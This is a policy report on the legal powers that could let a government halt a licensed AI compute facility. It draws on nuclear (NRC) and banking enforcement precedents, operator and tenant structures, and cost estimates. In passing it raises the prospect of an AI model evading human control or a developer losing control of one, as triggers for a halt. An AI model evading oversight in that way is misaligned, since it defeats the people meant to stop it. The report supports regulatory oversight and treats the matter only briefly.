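# Legal authority and triggers for ordering a licensed AI compute facility to halt operations

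## What a halt order is and what it would stop

A halt order is a binding government order to temporarily stop some or all of the computing at a large AI data center, or some or all of the work on a particular AI model. Regulators already have comparable powers over nuclear plants, banks and communications networks. For AI, the idea is based on the fact that the most capable models need enormous numbers of specialized chips in one place. Officials can find such a place, inspect it and order its machines off. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images and permits, covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.2 gigawatts.

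Governments commonly get the power to halt an industry's operations by licensing it. Nobody may operate without permission, and one condition of the permission is to stop when the regulator orders it. As of December 2026, no country appears to have such a license for AI computing. Data centers do need permits. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile of OpenAI's largest site in Texas, draws on an air permit application and a state building filing, but such documents concern emissions and construction, not what the machines compute.

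LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo written while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force, concludes that a robust US licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. Congress has not passed any since. Bills introduced in the US Congress and the UK Parliament in 2026 would create a halt power, but compute licenses remain hypothetical until one of them becomes law.

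### What goes on inside

A compute facility is a data center, or a cluster of machines inside one, large enough to train or run frontier AI models, the most capable of their time. Whoever drafts the law sets the size threshold. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which five senators proposed in December 2024 and which lapsed without a vote, defined a "covered data center" as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Abilene's capacity, about 2 × 10^21 eight-bit operations per second, is about twenty times that threshold, and any one of its eight buildings would exceed it.

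Training is the long computation that produces a model. Internal use covers the developer's experiments and its staff's work with models, including unreleased ones. Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running a finished model to answer their requests.

About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also found that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the final training run that produces a named model accounts for a small share of research and training spending. An order that stopped only the final run would therefore leave most of the machines running, some of them on experiments used to develop the next model.

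Training is also easier to stop than inference. Training software saves its state at intervals, so a run can resume after an orderly stop, typically delayed by the length of the halt plus the time since the last save. Customers notice a halt to inference within seconds.

A developer seldom has all its computing capacity at one site. Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Abilene, the flagship site, held about 255,000 of them. Switching it off then would have removed roughly 15 percent of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI could have kept running the same model on the other 85 percent, because a model is a set of files that engineers can copy.

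### Operator and tenant

The operator runs the building and the machines. The tenant is the developer or customer whose work runs on them. Google and Meta own most of the hardware they use, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Even the "operator" can be more than one company. At Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, the infrastructure company Crusoe built the site, Oracle owns the hardware and the workloads are OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a more layered arrangement for Anthropic at Lake Mariner, a site that the developer TeraWulf is building. Project companies own the buildings and borrow against them. Fluidstack leases the finished space and supplies it to Anthropic. A separate company, created for the purpose, buys the chips with money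 from other lenders and leases them to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent, and Broadcom has made a similar promise about most of the chip debt.

An agency's order ordinarily binds the persons it names, so it matters whether the order names the facility's operator, the tenant running work there, or both. If it names only the operator, the operator can cut power to the racks and stop the tenant's work at that site, whether or not the tenant has any legal duty of its own. But the tenant remains free to restart the same job on another operator's machines. An order naming only the tenant covers its work at every site but puts no duty on the people who control the power, which is a serious gap if the tenant refuses to comply or has lost control of the system. A workable order would probably name both, or rest on a statute that requires operators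 to carry out orders against their tenants.

SpaceX develops its own models and also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so an order to halt all computing at one of its sites might stop a competitor's work along with the work that prompted it.

### What a halt order is not

A halt order stops operations but leaves the license in force and the chips, buildings and saved models in place, with the expectation that work may resume. Revoking the license ends the right to operate. A fine punishes a breach, but the machines keep running during any legal dispute over it.

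Recalling a model means making its developer withdraw it from use wherever it runs. A recall can work better than a halt order when the danger comes from a released product, because copies may be running in a dozen facilities. It does little about a training run in progress, where there is no product to withdraw.

Cutting off the electricity is the crudest option, though it sounds like the simplest. It stops every tenant at once, and it can take down the cooling and the logs that investigators would want. Abilene draws on both on-site natural gas and grid power, so an order to the grid utility alone could leave part of the site running.

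### The parts of a halt power

Any law that lets a government stop a facility has to settle ten matters, whether its drafters think about them or not:

1. Decision-maker: the official or body who may sign the order.
2. Trigger: the fact or finding that the law requires first, such as a loss of control, in which an AI system does things its developer did not intend and cannot readily stop.
3. Evidence: how sure the decision-maker must be, and on what material.
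4. Notice: what the recipient learns about the reasons, and how long before the order binds.
5. Scope: the whole site, one building, one tenant, one model or one kind of work.
6. Immediate effect: whether the order binds on service, before the recipient has had a hearing.
7. Hearing: when the recipient may answer the case, and before whom.
8. Court review: which court, how soon, and how closely it looks.
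9. Ending: an expiry date, or the conditions for restarting and the person who confirms them.
10. Cost: who bears the loss from the stopped time.

A choice on one of these affects the others. If an official may act on thin evidence and before any hearing, the order should in fairness be narrow in scope, expire soon and be followed by an early hearing. Some statutes therefore split the power into a provisional order on preliminary evidence and a longer final order after a full finding. Another design is a self-executing duty, in which a license or statute requires the operator to shut down when a stated condition occurs, without an order from an official. This is fast, but it depends on the operator noticing the condition and admitting to it.

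### Where a US agency gets its power, and what a judge asks

An American regulator can order a dangerous activity to stop only if Congress has given it that power by statute, so a lawyer whose client receives a halt order first looks for the provision that authorizes it.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies act, distinguishes rules from orders. A rule typically sets a future requirement for a whole class of people, such as "every facility above a given size must keep a tested shutdown procedure," and the agency usually has to publish a draft and take public comments first. An order decides a matter for a particular party, such as "this operator must stop work on this model by noon." Suspending a license is an order. By default, the agency must give the licensee written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before suspending or revoking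 a license, unless the licensee acted willfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. This exception can allow a fast halt, though Congress often writes a more detailed emergency procedure into the statute for a particular industry.

A recipient who challenges an order under the Act usually has to show that it is "final agency action." The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. An official's telephone call asking a laboratory to pause would not meet this test. A provisional order is harder to classify, since it binds at once while the agency is still collecting evidence. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Court allowed an Idaho couple to sue over an environmental compliance order that exposed them to daily penalties, even though the agency had offered further discussion. A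 halt statute could remove the doubt by stating when the recipient can seek court review. Filing suit does not normally suspend an order, so the recipient also needs a stay, which is a court's decision to suspend the order while the case proceeds.

The judge then asks whether the statute gave the agency this power, which judges decide for themselves, and whether the agency followed the required procedure. The judge can also overturn the decision if it was "arbitrary and capricious." Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), she checks whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and gave reasons that connect it to the decision, so she can uphold a halt she would not have ordered herself. She works from the record the agency had when it acted, and reasons that its lawyers think of later do not count. The agency therefore needs to write down its reasons by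 the time it orders a halt, even in an emergency.

### A reference facility and the price of a day

Any argument about hearings or compensation depends on what a lost day costs, so the example used here is a US site with 1 gigawatt of power for its computing equipment. The closest real site is Abilene, which Epoch AI estimates at 824 megawatts, about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $31.2 billion, with around 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips in each 103-megawatt building. Scaling those figures to 1 gigawatt gives just under half a million chips, 1.2 million H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $38 billion.

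Other estimates of the capital cost differ, partly because they measure gigawatts differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The total is nearer $30 billion per gigawatt when the gigawatt also covers power for cooling and other overheads. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. This report uses a round $40 billion for the reference facility.

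The value of a day is harder to estimate, and the public figures measure different things. Epoch AI has modeled what a typical 1-gigawatt site costs a large US cloud company to own and run. The Energy Mag reports the revenue and active power of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis quoted a going rental rate on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The outlines of two large contracts are also public. TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion* describes OpenAI's contract with Oracle. For Google's contract with SpaceX, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) gives the price and The Next Web gives the number of chips. On the tenant's side, Patel gave a figure for Anthropic's revenue in another Dwarkesh Podcast interview.

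| Measure | Published figure | Per gigawatt per day |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to own and run (Epoch AI) | $8.5 million per megawatt a year | $23 million |
| CoreWeave revenue, second quarter of 2026 (The Energy Mag) | $2.58 billion, as active power rose from about 1 to 1.5 gigawatts | about $23 million |
| Rental rate (Dwarkesh Podcast) | about $10 billion per gigawatt, read as yearly | $27 million |
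| OpenAI–Oracle contract (TechRadar) | $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts | $36 million |
| Google–SpaceX contract (Bloomberg, The Next Web) | $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips | very roughly $130 million |
| Anthropic's revenue at its highest (Dwarkesh Podcast) | $50 million per megawatt, read as yearly | $137 million |

Four of the six figures fall between $23 million and $36 million, so $30 million a day is a reasonable working price for the reference facility's computing. The Google contract is an outlier. Google called it bridge capacity for surging demand, and the conversion assumes that SpaceX's chips are packed as densely as Abilene's.

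The $137 million, by contrast, is what the tenant earns from its customers. It is close to the maximum because it is calculated as if the whole site served customers at Anthropic's best rate. A site that split its work evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI's fleet did in 2025, would bring in about half as much. The tenant would lose even less if it could move customers to other sites.

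The operator saves very little by standing idle. Power costs about $1.6 million a day at the electricity price and usage in Epoch AI's cost model. Nearly all the rest of the $23 million a day covers chips and buildings that somebody has already paid for or borrowed against. A law that enforced halt orders only through daily fines would therefore have to set them near $30 million for a site of this size, or some operators would find it cheaper to pay the fine and keep running.

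At the working price, a three-day provisional order costs about $90 million in lost computing, and a ninety-day order costs about $2.7 billion. The operator might also lose its tenant during the longer order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either side may end Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. Some operators have weak finances. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that CoreWeave lost $709 million on revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that some of its bonds have yielded more than 16 percent. Such a company could fail during a long halt even if its tenant were entirely at fault, unless the law or its contracts shifted the cost to someone else.

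## Nuclear regulation: orders that take effect before a hearing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's civilian reactors and nuclear materials. The NRC can order a licensee to shut down immediately, before holding a hearing. This procedure, set out in section 2.202 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is probably the closest existing model for halting a licensed compute facility.

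### Who can sign an order, and whom it binds

The NRC's power to issue immediately effective orders comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 161 authorizes orders that the Commission considers necessary or desirable to protect health or to minimize danger to life or property. Section 189 lets people whose interests are affected ask for a hearing. The NRC also relies on the Administrative Procedure Act's exceptions to advance notice. According to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), section 2.202 of the agency's regulations has provided for immediately effective orders since 1962.

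NRC staff can issue an order without a vote by the five commissioners. The NRC's Enforcement Policy (2020) delegates that power to the executive director for operations, two deputies and, with some limits, the head of the Office of Enforcement. Directors of the technical offices can issue orders that do not allege any violation.

An order can also bind people who hold no license. In 1991 the NRC extended the rule to anyone within its jurisdiction, mainly so it could act against contractors and employees whose misconduct put a licensee in breach. A compute law that licensed only operators would need a similar provision for its orders to bind tenants.

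### What the order has to contain

The official who drafts the order has to justify both the action and the decision not to wait for a hearing. To justify the action, the official must allege either violations or "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that are sufficient ground, according to eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, the government's online text of the rule. A licensee can therefore receive an order without having broken a rule.

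The official can make the order effective immediately only after finding that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation or the conduct that caused it was willful. The order must state the reasons for this finding and specify the action, the effective date and the issues for a hearing.

The NRC can make an order take effect immediately because a violation was willful, even if no danger is imminent. It treats willful violations as especially serious because its program depends on licensees being honest. In 2014, two industry groups, the Nuclear Energy Institute and STARS Alliance, asked it to drop willfulness as a separate ground. The institute's letter, *NEI Comments on Proposed Changes to Deliberate Misconduct and Immediate Effectives Rules* (Ginsberg 2014), accepted that the agency needs immediate orders against imminent threats but argued that they should be rare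 and narrowly tailored. The NRC declined the request. The industry had a point, since a false report from last year is a weak reason to shut a plant today unless it casts doubt on the company's current reports.

Unless the order sets another period, the recipient has 20 days to file a sworn answer that admits or denies each allegation. It can demand a hearing in that answer. Anyone else whom the order may adversely affect has the same 20 days to request a hearing.

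### Asking for the order to be lifted

The recipient must obey in the meantime. The full hearing decides whether the order was justified, and it can take a long time. The rule requires the hearing to proceed "expeditiously" but lets the presiding officer delay it for good cause, such as a criminal investigation, as long as the delay does not violate constitutional due process.

A quicker remedy is a motion to set aside the order's immediate effectiveness. The recipient files it with or before the answer and attaches affidavits or other evidence. NRC staff normally have five days to respond in writing. The presiding officer (a licensing board or an administrative law judge) can hear live witnesses, but neither side gets subpoenas or discovery (the process by which parties obtain each other's documents). The presiding officer may not suspend the order while considering the motion.

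When the NRC proposed this procedure in *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990), it expected a decision within 15 days of the motion reaching the presiding officer, but the rule sets no such deadline. If that expectation held, a recipient who filed on the first day would have a ruling in a little over two weeks, and one who took the full 20 days to file would wait about five weeks. At the $30 million a day assumed for the reference compute facility, those waits would cost about $450 million and just over $1 billion.

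Even if the recipient wins the motion, the plant must stay shut until the commissioners act on the ruling, and the rule gives them no deadline. A ruling for the staff is final agency action on immediate effectiveness, so the recipient can take that issue to a federal court of appeals. The industry groups asked the NRC to make its staff apply for a stay if the staff lost the motion and wanted to keep the order in force. The agency replied that this was beyond the scope of its rulemaking.

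Only a person to whom the NRC issued the order can file the motion. If a compute statute used the same wording, an AI developer renting space in a halted building could ask for a hearing, but it could not ask for the halt to be lifted in the meantime unless the order also named the developer. The statute could fix this by letting both tenants and operators file the motion.

### How much evidence is "adequate"

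The presiding officer must uphold an order's immediate effectiveness if "adequate evidence" supports it. To challenge it, the recipient must show that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error."

The NRC modeled this test on probable cause, the standard police must meet for an arrest or a search warrant. Evidence is adequate if the staff have reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a person of reasonable caution to believe that the charge of willful misconduct is true, or that the ordered action is necessary for public health, safety or the public interest. A sworn statement from a knowledgeable NRC official can be enough, even if the official did not witness the events. Under the 1990 explanation, the presiding officer does not weigh the two sides' evidence and draws every inference in the staff's favor.

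A licensing board stated the test somewhat differently in 2005, in a case about Safety Light Corporation's site in Bloomsburg, Pennsylvania. As quoted by the NRC, the board called for "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant) evidence." Preponderant evidence would make the allegation more likely true than not, so an order can in principle survive when the odds are less than even. The board required adequate evidence that the licensee had violated a requirement and that the violation either was willful or posed a risk requiring immediate action. "Substantial" sounds more demanding than probable cause, and the agency has never fully reconciled the two versions. When the industry groups asked the NRC to define adequate evidence more closely, it did not do so.

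The test came from government contracting, where courts had allowed agencies to suspend companies from bidding before any hearing. The NRC cited those decisions as applying where the government's interest was significant and the risk of wrongly harming someone was slight. The second condition is harder for a new AI regulator to meet, because its staff would have little experience of false alarms and the recipient of an order could not use discovery to expose one.

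### Peach Bottom, 1987

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, effective immediately. Days earlier, the agency had learned that control room staff were sleeping on duty. According to the order, operators and shift supervisors had periodically slept or been otherwise inattentive for at least five months, particularly at night. The NRC concluded that shift management knew or should have known. One of the plant's two reactors was running at the time, and the other was already down for refueling.

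The operators' conduct alone was enough to justify the order, because a reactor's safety depends on alert operators. There had been no accident, and the NRC did not need to show that any equipment was faulty. The evidence was also easy to understand, because the question was whether people had been asleep at the controls.

Restarting took much longer. The order required the company to submit a plan and obtain the NRC's approval, and the agency wanted changes in management as well as in the control room. The first reactor restarted in spring 1989 and the second late that year. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million in 1988, a tiny amount compared with the cost of a two-year outage. An outage of that length at the reference compute facility would cost about $22 billion, more than half what it cost to build.

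### Davis-Besse, 2001

The NRC prepared to use the same power at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but did not. In early 2001, engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid, or head, of a reactor vessel. That August, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify waiting. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

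NRC staff drafted an order that would have closed the plant by December 31, 2001. After weeks of meetings with FirstEnergy, they dropped the order, and the company agreed to shut the plant down by February 16, 2002. In March, workers found a cavity in the vessel head about the size of a football. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back water at over 2,000 pounds per square inch.

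The staff had been worried about cracked nozzles. They found some, but the corrosion, which nobody had predicted, was the more serious danger. Officials had good reason to want an inspection, but they could not have met a legal test that required them to identify the exact hazard in advance.

The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The report also found that the agency seemed to have informally required absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant, a much higher standard than the law set. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the criticism and defended the staff's decision as a judgment about safety.

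In May 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had no specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. The staff had used guidance meant for license changes, had not always followed it, and had mostly not documented how they applied it. GAO also found that the staff's risk estimate was too low, though even that estimate was higher than the level the NRC generally accepted.

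The adequate-evidence test was already in force in 2001, and cracks at similar reactors, together with an overdue inspection, would arguably have met it. The staff's reluctance seems to have been the larger obstacle. A compute regulator would face stronger pressure of the same kind, since the 47 days between the two shutdown dates would be worth about $1.4 billion at the reference facility. Written guidance on when to order a halt, agreed before any particular company's money is at stake, would help officials resist that pressure.

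### Geisen and the 2015 rule

The NRC staff had also relied on false information in FirstEnergy's letters from autumn 2001, which overstated how thoroughly the company had inspected the vessel head in earlier years. FirstEnergy agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million to resolve the criminal case, and the government also pursued cases against individual employees.

One was David Geisen, a former engineering manager. On January 4, 2006, the NRC issued an immediately effective order barring him from the nuclear industry for five years. The NRC said he had knowingly helped submit incomplete or inaccurate information. A federal jury later convicted him of making false statements. The judge had told jurors they could convict if he knew the statements were false or had deliberately avoided finding out, and the jurors did not specify which they had found.

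The NRC's misconduct rule covered only actual knowledge, so its staff could not rely on the conviction alone and had to prove their case at a hearing. The licensing board ruled against them in August 2009 because they had not shown that Geisen knew the information was false, and the commissioners upheld the decision in 2010. By the time the board ruled, Geisen had been under the ban for more than three and a half years.

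Geisen had never filed a motion against the order's immediate effect. But Judge Farrar, a member of the board, noticed that the rule could be read as requiring the target of an order to prove within 20 days that the order rested on mere suspicion. The commissioners asked for a clarification, which became the 2015 rule.

That rule divides the burden of proof. The recipient has the "burden of going forward," meaning it must file the motion and offer some evidence against the order. The staff have the "burden of persuasion," meaning they must convince the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the order's grounds and that immediate effect is warranted. The NRC called this a clarification, and its 1990 proposal had divided the burden the same way. The 2015 rule also confirmed that the presiding officer can order live testimony.

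The NRC dropped a related proposal to treat deliberate ignorance as misconduct, after five of the six commenters opposed it. It also declined to require its staff to give the recipient of an order the investigation report and all the evidence. A person challenging an immediate order may therefore have to rebut the staff's case without having seen the whole file.

### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

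In Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, President Trump directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The core of section 2.202 appears unchanged. The text in force in July 2026 had the same grounds, 20-day period and burdens of proof. According to the eCFR, the NRC had amended the section only once since 2020, on March 30, 2026. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives the same date for the final version of Part 53, a new set of reactor licensing rules. Section 2.202 now refers to Part 53 in its provision on orders that change a plant's license.

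The NRC has changed its hearing procedures more substantially for license applications. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) describes a first round of changes in November 2025. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) changed the hearings that the law requires in some licensing cases. A larger rule sets schedules for contested applications. Gayed's *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (2026) reports that the agency published it on November 3, 2026, and that most cases should now finish in 11 to 13.5 months. The rule takes effect 30 days after publication and applies to hearing opportunities that open after that, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

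The draft of that rule, NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), predicted that enforcement cases would be "only minimally impacted." It proposed some changes to general hearing rules, such as requiring companies to appear through a lawyer and making extensions harder to get. But the new schedules are for people seeking a license, so a licensee fighting a shutdown order is still promised only an expeditious hearing.

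More rules are due by March 2027, including one on reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting. None of the titles on the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's September 2026 list refers to enforcement orders.

### What would carry over to compute

A compute license would give the regulator some of the NRC's advantages. The regulator would be dealing with a known licensee that had a legal duty to obey and something to lose. It could also make restarting conditional on a plan it had approved, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

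It could also station inspectors on site. The NRC has resident inspectors at operating reactors, whose knowledge can support a sworn statement at short notice. Inspectors at a compute facility would need access to records of which tenant was running what, because this would be hard to tell by looking at the machines. Inspectors can still miss problems. GAO found that the NRC should have detected the corrosion at Davis-Besse, and that the information from its inspections was inaccurate and incomplete.

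The third advantage is an agreed account of what makes a facility safe. Under the NRC's Enforcement Policy, a plant that complies with the agency's requirements is presumed to protect the public adequately. A serious breach is therefore itself evidence of danger, though the agency can tolerate minor breaches and respond to new hazards that its rules did not anticipate. Reactor licenses also include technical specifications that require shutdown when certain limits are exceeded. A compute license could similarly require a tested shutdown procedure, accurate reports of large training runs and secure logs. Officials could prove a breach of these conditions without first settling how dangerous the model was.

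The adequate-evidence test would work well for such breaches but would be much harder to apply to a claim that a model itself is dangerous. Reactor engineers have decades of accidents and near misses to learn from, and they can use cracks at one plant to help assess the risk at another. They also have measurable limits on pressure, temperature and leakage that a company and its regulator both accept. A compute facility's meters show how much power the chips are drawing, but not whether the model they are training will try to evade human control. Tests of the model's behavior provide some evidence, but experts may disagree about what a worrying result means. Until they agree on more, two officials of "reasonable caution" could reach opposite conclusions from the same result about whether to halt the work.

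## Banking: cease-and-desist orders and the "unsafe or unsound practice" test

US bank regulators can order a bank to stop a practice that no rule forbids if it is "unsafe or unsound." They consider first whether the bank's managers are acting imprudently and then what harm might follow. A compute regulator could use a similar test when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is but agree that its developer has been careless.

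The power comes from section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, also known as 12 U.S.C. 1818. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) uses it for national banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for many state-chartered banks, and the Federal Reserve for other state banks and for bank holding companies. An order typically stops a practice and leaves the bank open. (Prompt corrective action, a separate system, restricts a bank as its capital falls.)

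### From charges to a final order

Subsection (b) in the Federal Reserve's *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution* sets out the ordinary procedure. The agency first serves a notice of charges. It can do this if it believes the bank has engaged, is engaging or is about to engage in an unsafe or unsound practice. Violating a law, a rule or a written condition is a separate ground. The agency can also charge individuals, such as directors and employees.

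The notice states the facts and sets a hearing 30 to 60 days later. An administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a decision, but the agency must make the final decision within 90 days of telling the parties that the case is ready. A contested order takes effect 30 days after the agency serves it, and the bank has the same 30 days to petition a federal court of appeals. Unless the bank asks for an earlier hearing, it can therefore continue the practice for at least two months after the notice.

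A contested case can take much longer. In September 2011 the OCC charged Patrick Adams, the former head of T Bank in Dallas, over the bank's handling of checks that merchants had created remotely on consumers' accounts. The hearing took place in early 2012. The head of the OCC ruled on the legal questions three years after the charges, then dropped the case because sending it back for new findings of fact would have taken still longer (Curry, 2014, *Final Decision Terminating Enforcement Action*).

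In a final order, the agency can forbid the practice and also restrict the bank's growth and activities, or require the bank to sell assets, cancel contracts, or hire qualified staff. A compute regulator with similar options could cap the number of chips available to one tenant without stopping the whole site.

### The temporary order

Under subsection (c), the agency can issue a temporary order that binds the bank as soon as it is served, before any hearing. The agency must serve a notice of charges beforehand or at the same time. It must also determine that, before the ordinary proceedings end, the practice is likely to cause insolvency or a significant loss of assets or earnings, weaken the bank's condition, or otherwise prejudice depositors' interests.

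Under the nuclear procedure, a willful violation can justify an immediate order even if no danger is imminent. The bank regulator, by contrast, has to predict harm, except in cases of bad records (described below) or false advertising about deposit insurance. The prediction covers the whole period until the proceedings end, so slow hearings make an order easier to justify.

Congress has also lowered the threshold since it created the power. For savings associations, *Public Law 89-695* (1966) required a "substantial" loss of assets or earnings, or a likelihood of "seriously" prejudicing the interests of account holders. The current text requires only a "significant" loss and omits the word "seriously".

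The bank has ten days to ask a federal district court to set aside, limit or suspend the temporary order. This is a better remedy than a nuclear licensee has, because the bank can go straight to an independent judge. The bank must still obey the order while the judge considers the request, and the statute sets no deadline for a ruling.

The temporary order also has no expiry date, so unless a court intervenes, it lasts until the agency drops the charges or a final order replaces it. If a temporary order against the reference compute facility lasted as long as the Adams case, the lost computing would cost about $33 billion, most of the $40 billion spent to build the facility. A compute statute that copied subsection (c) would need to add a time limit.

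The agency can also act when a bank's books are so incomplete or inaccurate that it cannot determine the bank's financial condition through normal supervision. It can order the bank to stop the activity that caused the problem or to restore the books, and it does not have to show that harm is likely. The order ends when the proceedings do, or earlier if the agency finds that the books are accurate. This may be the most useful part of the statute for AI, because it lets a regulator act when it cannot tell how much danger there is.

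Congress has reused the temporary order elsewhere. The U.S. Code's *Temporary cease-and-desist orders* contains nearly the same wording for government-sponsored housing finance companies.

### What counts as unsafe or unsound

Congress never defined "unsafe or unsound practice." Before 1966, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised savings and loan associations, could only expel a badly run association from the federal system or take it into custody. Cease-and-desist orders gave the board a milder option. Some members of Congress worried that the phrase gave regulators unlimited power, and the board's chairman, John Horne, supplied a definition.

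Under Horne's definition, conduct is unsafe or unsound if it is "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and its possible consequences, if it continued, include abnormal risk, loss or damage to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds. His examples included paying excessive dividends, ignoring borrowers' ability to repay and keeping too little cash available.

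Courts have disagreed about how serious the risk must be. The Fifth Circuit interpreted the test narrowly in *Gulf Federal Savings and Loan Association v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board* (Clark, 1981). Gulf Federal, a Louisiana lender, had promised more than 400 borrowers one method of calculating interest and used another, so a borrower with an 8 percent loan paid about 8.11 percent. The board ordered refunds, arguing that Gulf Federal risked having to repay the money and losing public confidence.

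The court reversed the order. It limited "unsafe or unsound practice" to practices with a "reasonably direct effect" on an association's financial soundness, and a small, remote liability did not qualify. Judge Clark added that the order would make Gulf Federal suffer the loss immediately. He wrote that letting the board act whenever the public might think a lender unfair would result in "open-ended supervision."

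The Third Circuit took a similar view in *Seidman v. Office of Thrift Supervision* (1994). Bailey, an officer of the Crestmont savings association, had committed it to a loan while his colleague Seidman still had a conflict of interest in the property. The court agreed that this was imprudent but canceled the order against Bailey because the loan did not pose an abnormal risk to Crestmont's financial stability. Judge Stapleton disagreed and attributed the absence of any loss to luck. He had a point, because a regulator that has to wait for a careless act to threaten the whole institution will miss many chances to prevent harm.

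Other courts stayed closer to Horne. When a bank cited *Gulf Federal* and *Seidman*, the Eighth Circuit (1996) said its own settled test covered conduct that "might result in abnormal risk or loss." In the Adams decision, Curry rejected *Gulf Federal* and reaffirmed the Horne definition, partly because he expected courts to defer to the agency's interpretation, a kind of deference the Supreme Court has since ended.

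### The rule of 2026

The OCC and FDIC proposed their own definition in the Federal Register (2025) on October 30, 2025. They received 36 comments and published the final version in the Federal Register (2026) on September 1, 2026. It took effect on November 2 and applies only to future supervision and enforcement.

The rule keeps Horne's requirement of imprudence but narrows the rest:

| Version | How probable the harm must be | Which harm counts |
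|---|---|---|
| Horne (1966) | Possible, if the practice continues | Abnormal risk, loss or damage to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds |
| *Gulf Federal* and *Seidman* | More than remote | A threat to the institution's financial soundness or stability |
| OCC and FDIC rule (2026) | Likely, if the practice continues, or already caused | Material harm to the bank's financial condition, or a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund |

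The agencies declined to set numerical thresholds for "likely" or "material." They did not define "likely" as more probable than not, reasoning that nobody can quantify future events so precisely. They also declined to set a time horizon or to list the standards of prudent operation, which they left to examiners' judgment based on "objective facts and sound reasoning." Harm to financial condition means harm to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Weak cybersecurity can still count as an unsafe or unsound practice if it is likely to cause material losses.

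The proposal would have applied the same definition to individuals, but the final rule does not. The agencies realized that one employee can rarely do material harm to a very large bank. Under the proposal, a reckless lender at such a bank might have escaped any penalty, moved to a smaller bank, and done the same thing there.

Supporters of the rule say examiners had been taking up too much of banks' time with policies and paperwork. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision* argues that the rule should reduce examiner overreach and make supervision more consistent, but that its success depends on how the agencies implement it. The rule also restricts "matters requiring attention," the warnings that examiners give banks short of a formal order. The OCC expects the banks it supervises to save more than $100 million a year from receiving fewer of these warnings.

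Opponents fear that regulators will now act too late. Americans for Financial Reform's *AFREF Opposes Trump Administration Efforts to Weaken Bank Supervision* (2025) argued that the proposal would stop supervisors from dealing with emerging risks before they grew into bank failures. Other commenters pointed to risks that are unlikely but could cause severe harm. The agencies replied that examiners can still issue a warning under a lower standard, if harm "could reasonably be expected" under foreseeable conditions. They believe this standard would have covered Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates in 2022, the year before it failed.

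Sufranski (2025), a lawyer commenting on the proposal in a personal capacity, also objected on legal grounds. He argued in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* that the agencies may decide whether a particular practice is unsafe but may not redefine the term. He considered Horne's definition the best reading of the statute because Congress had relied on it. If a court agreed, it would strike down the rule.

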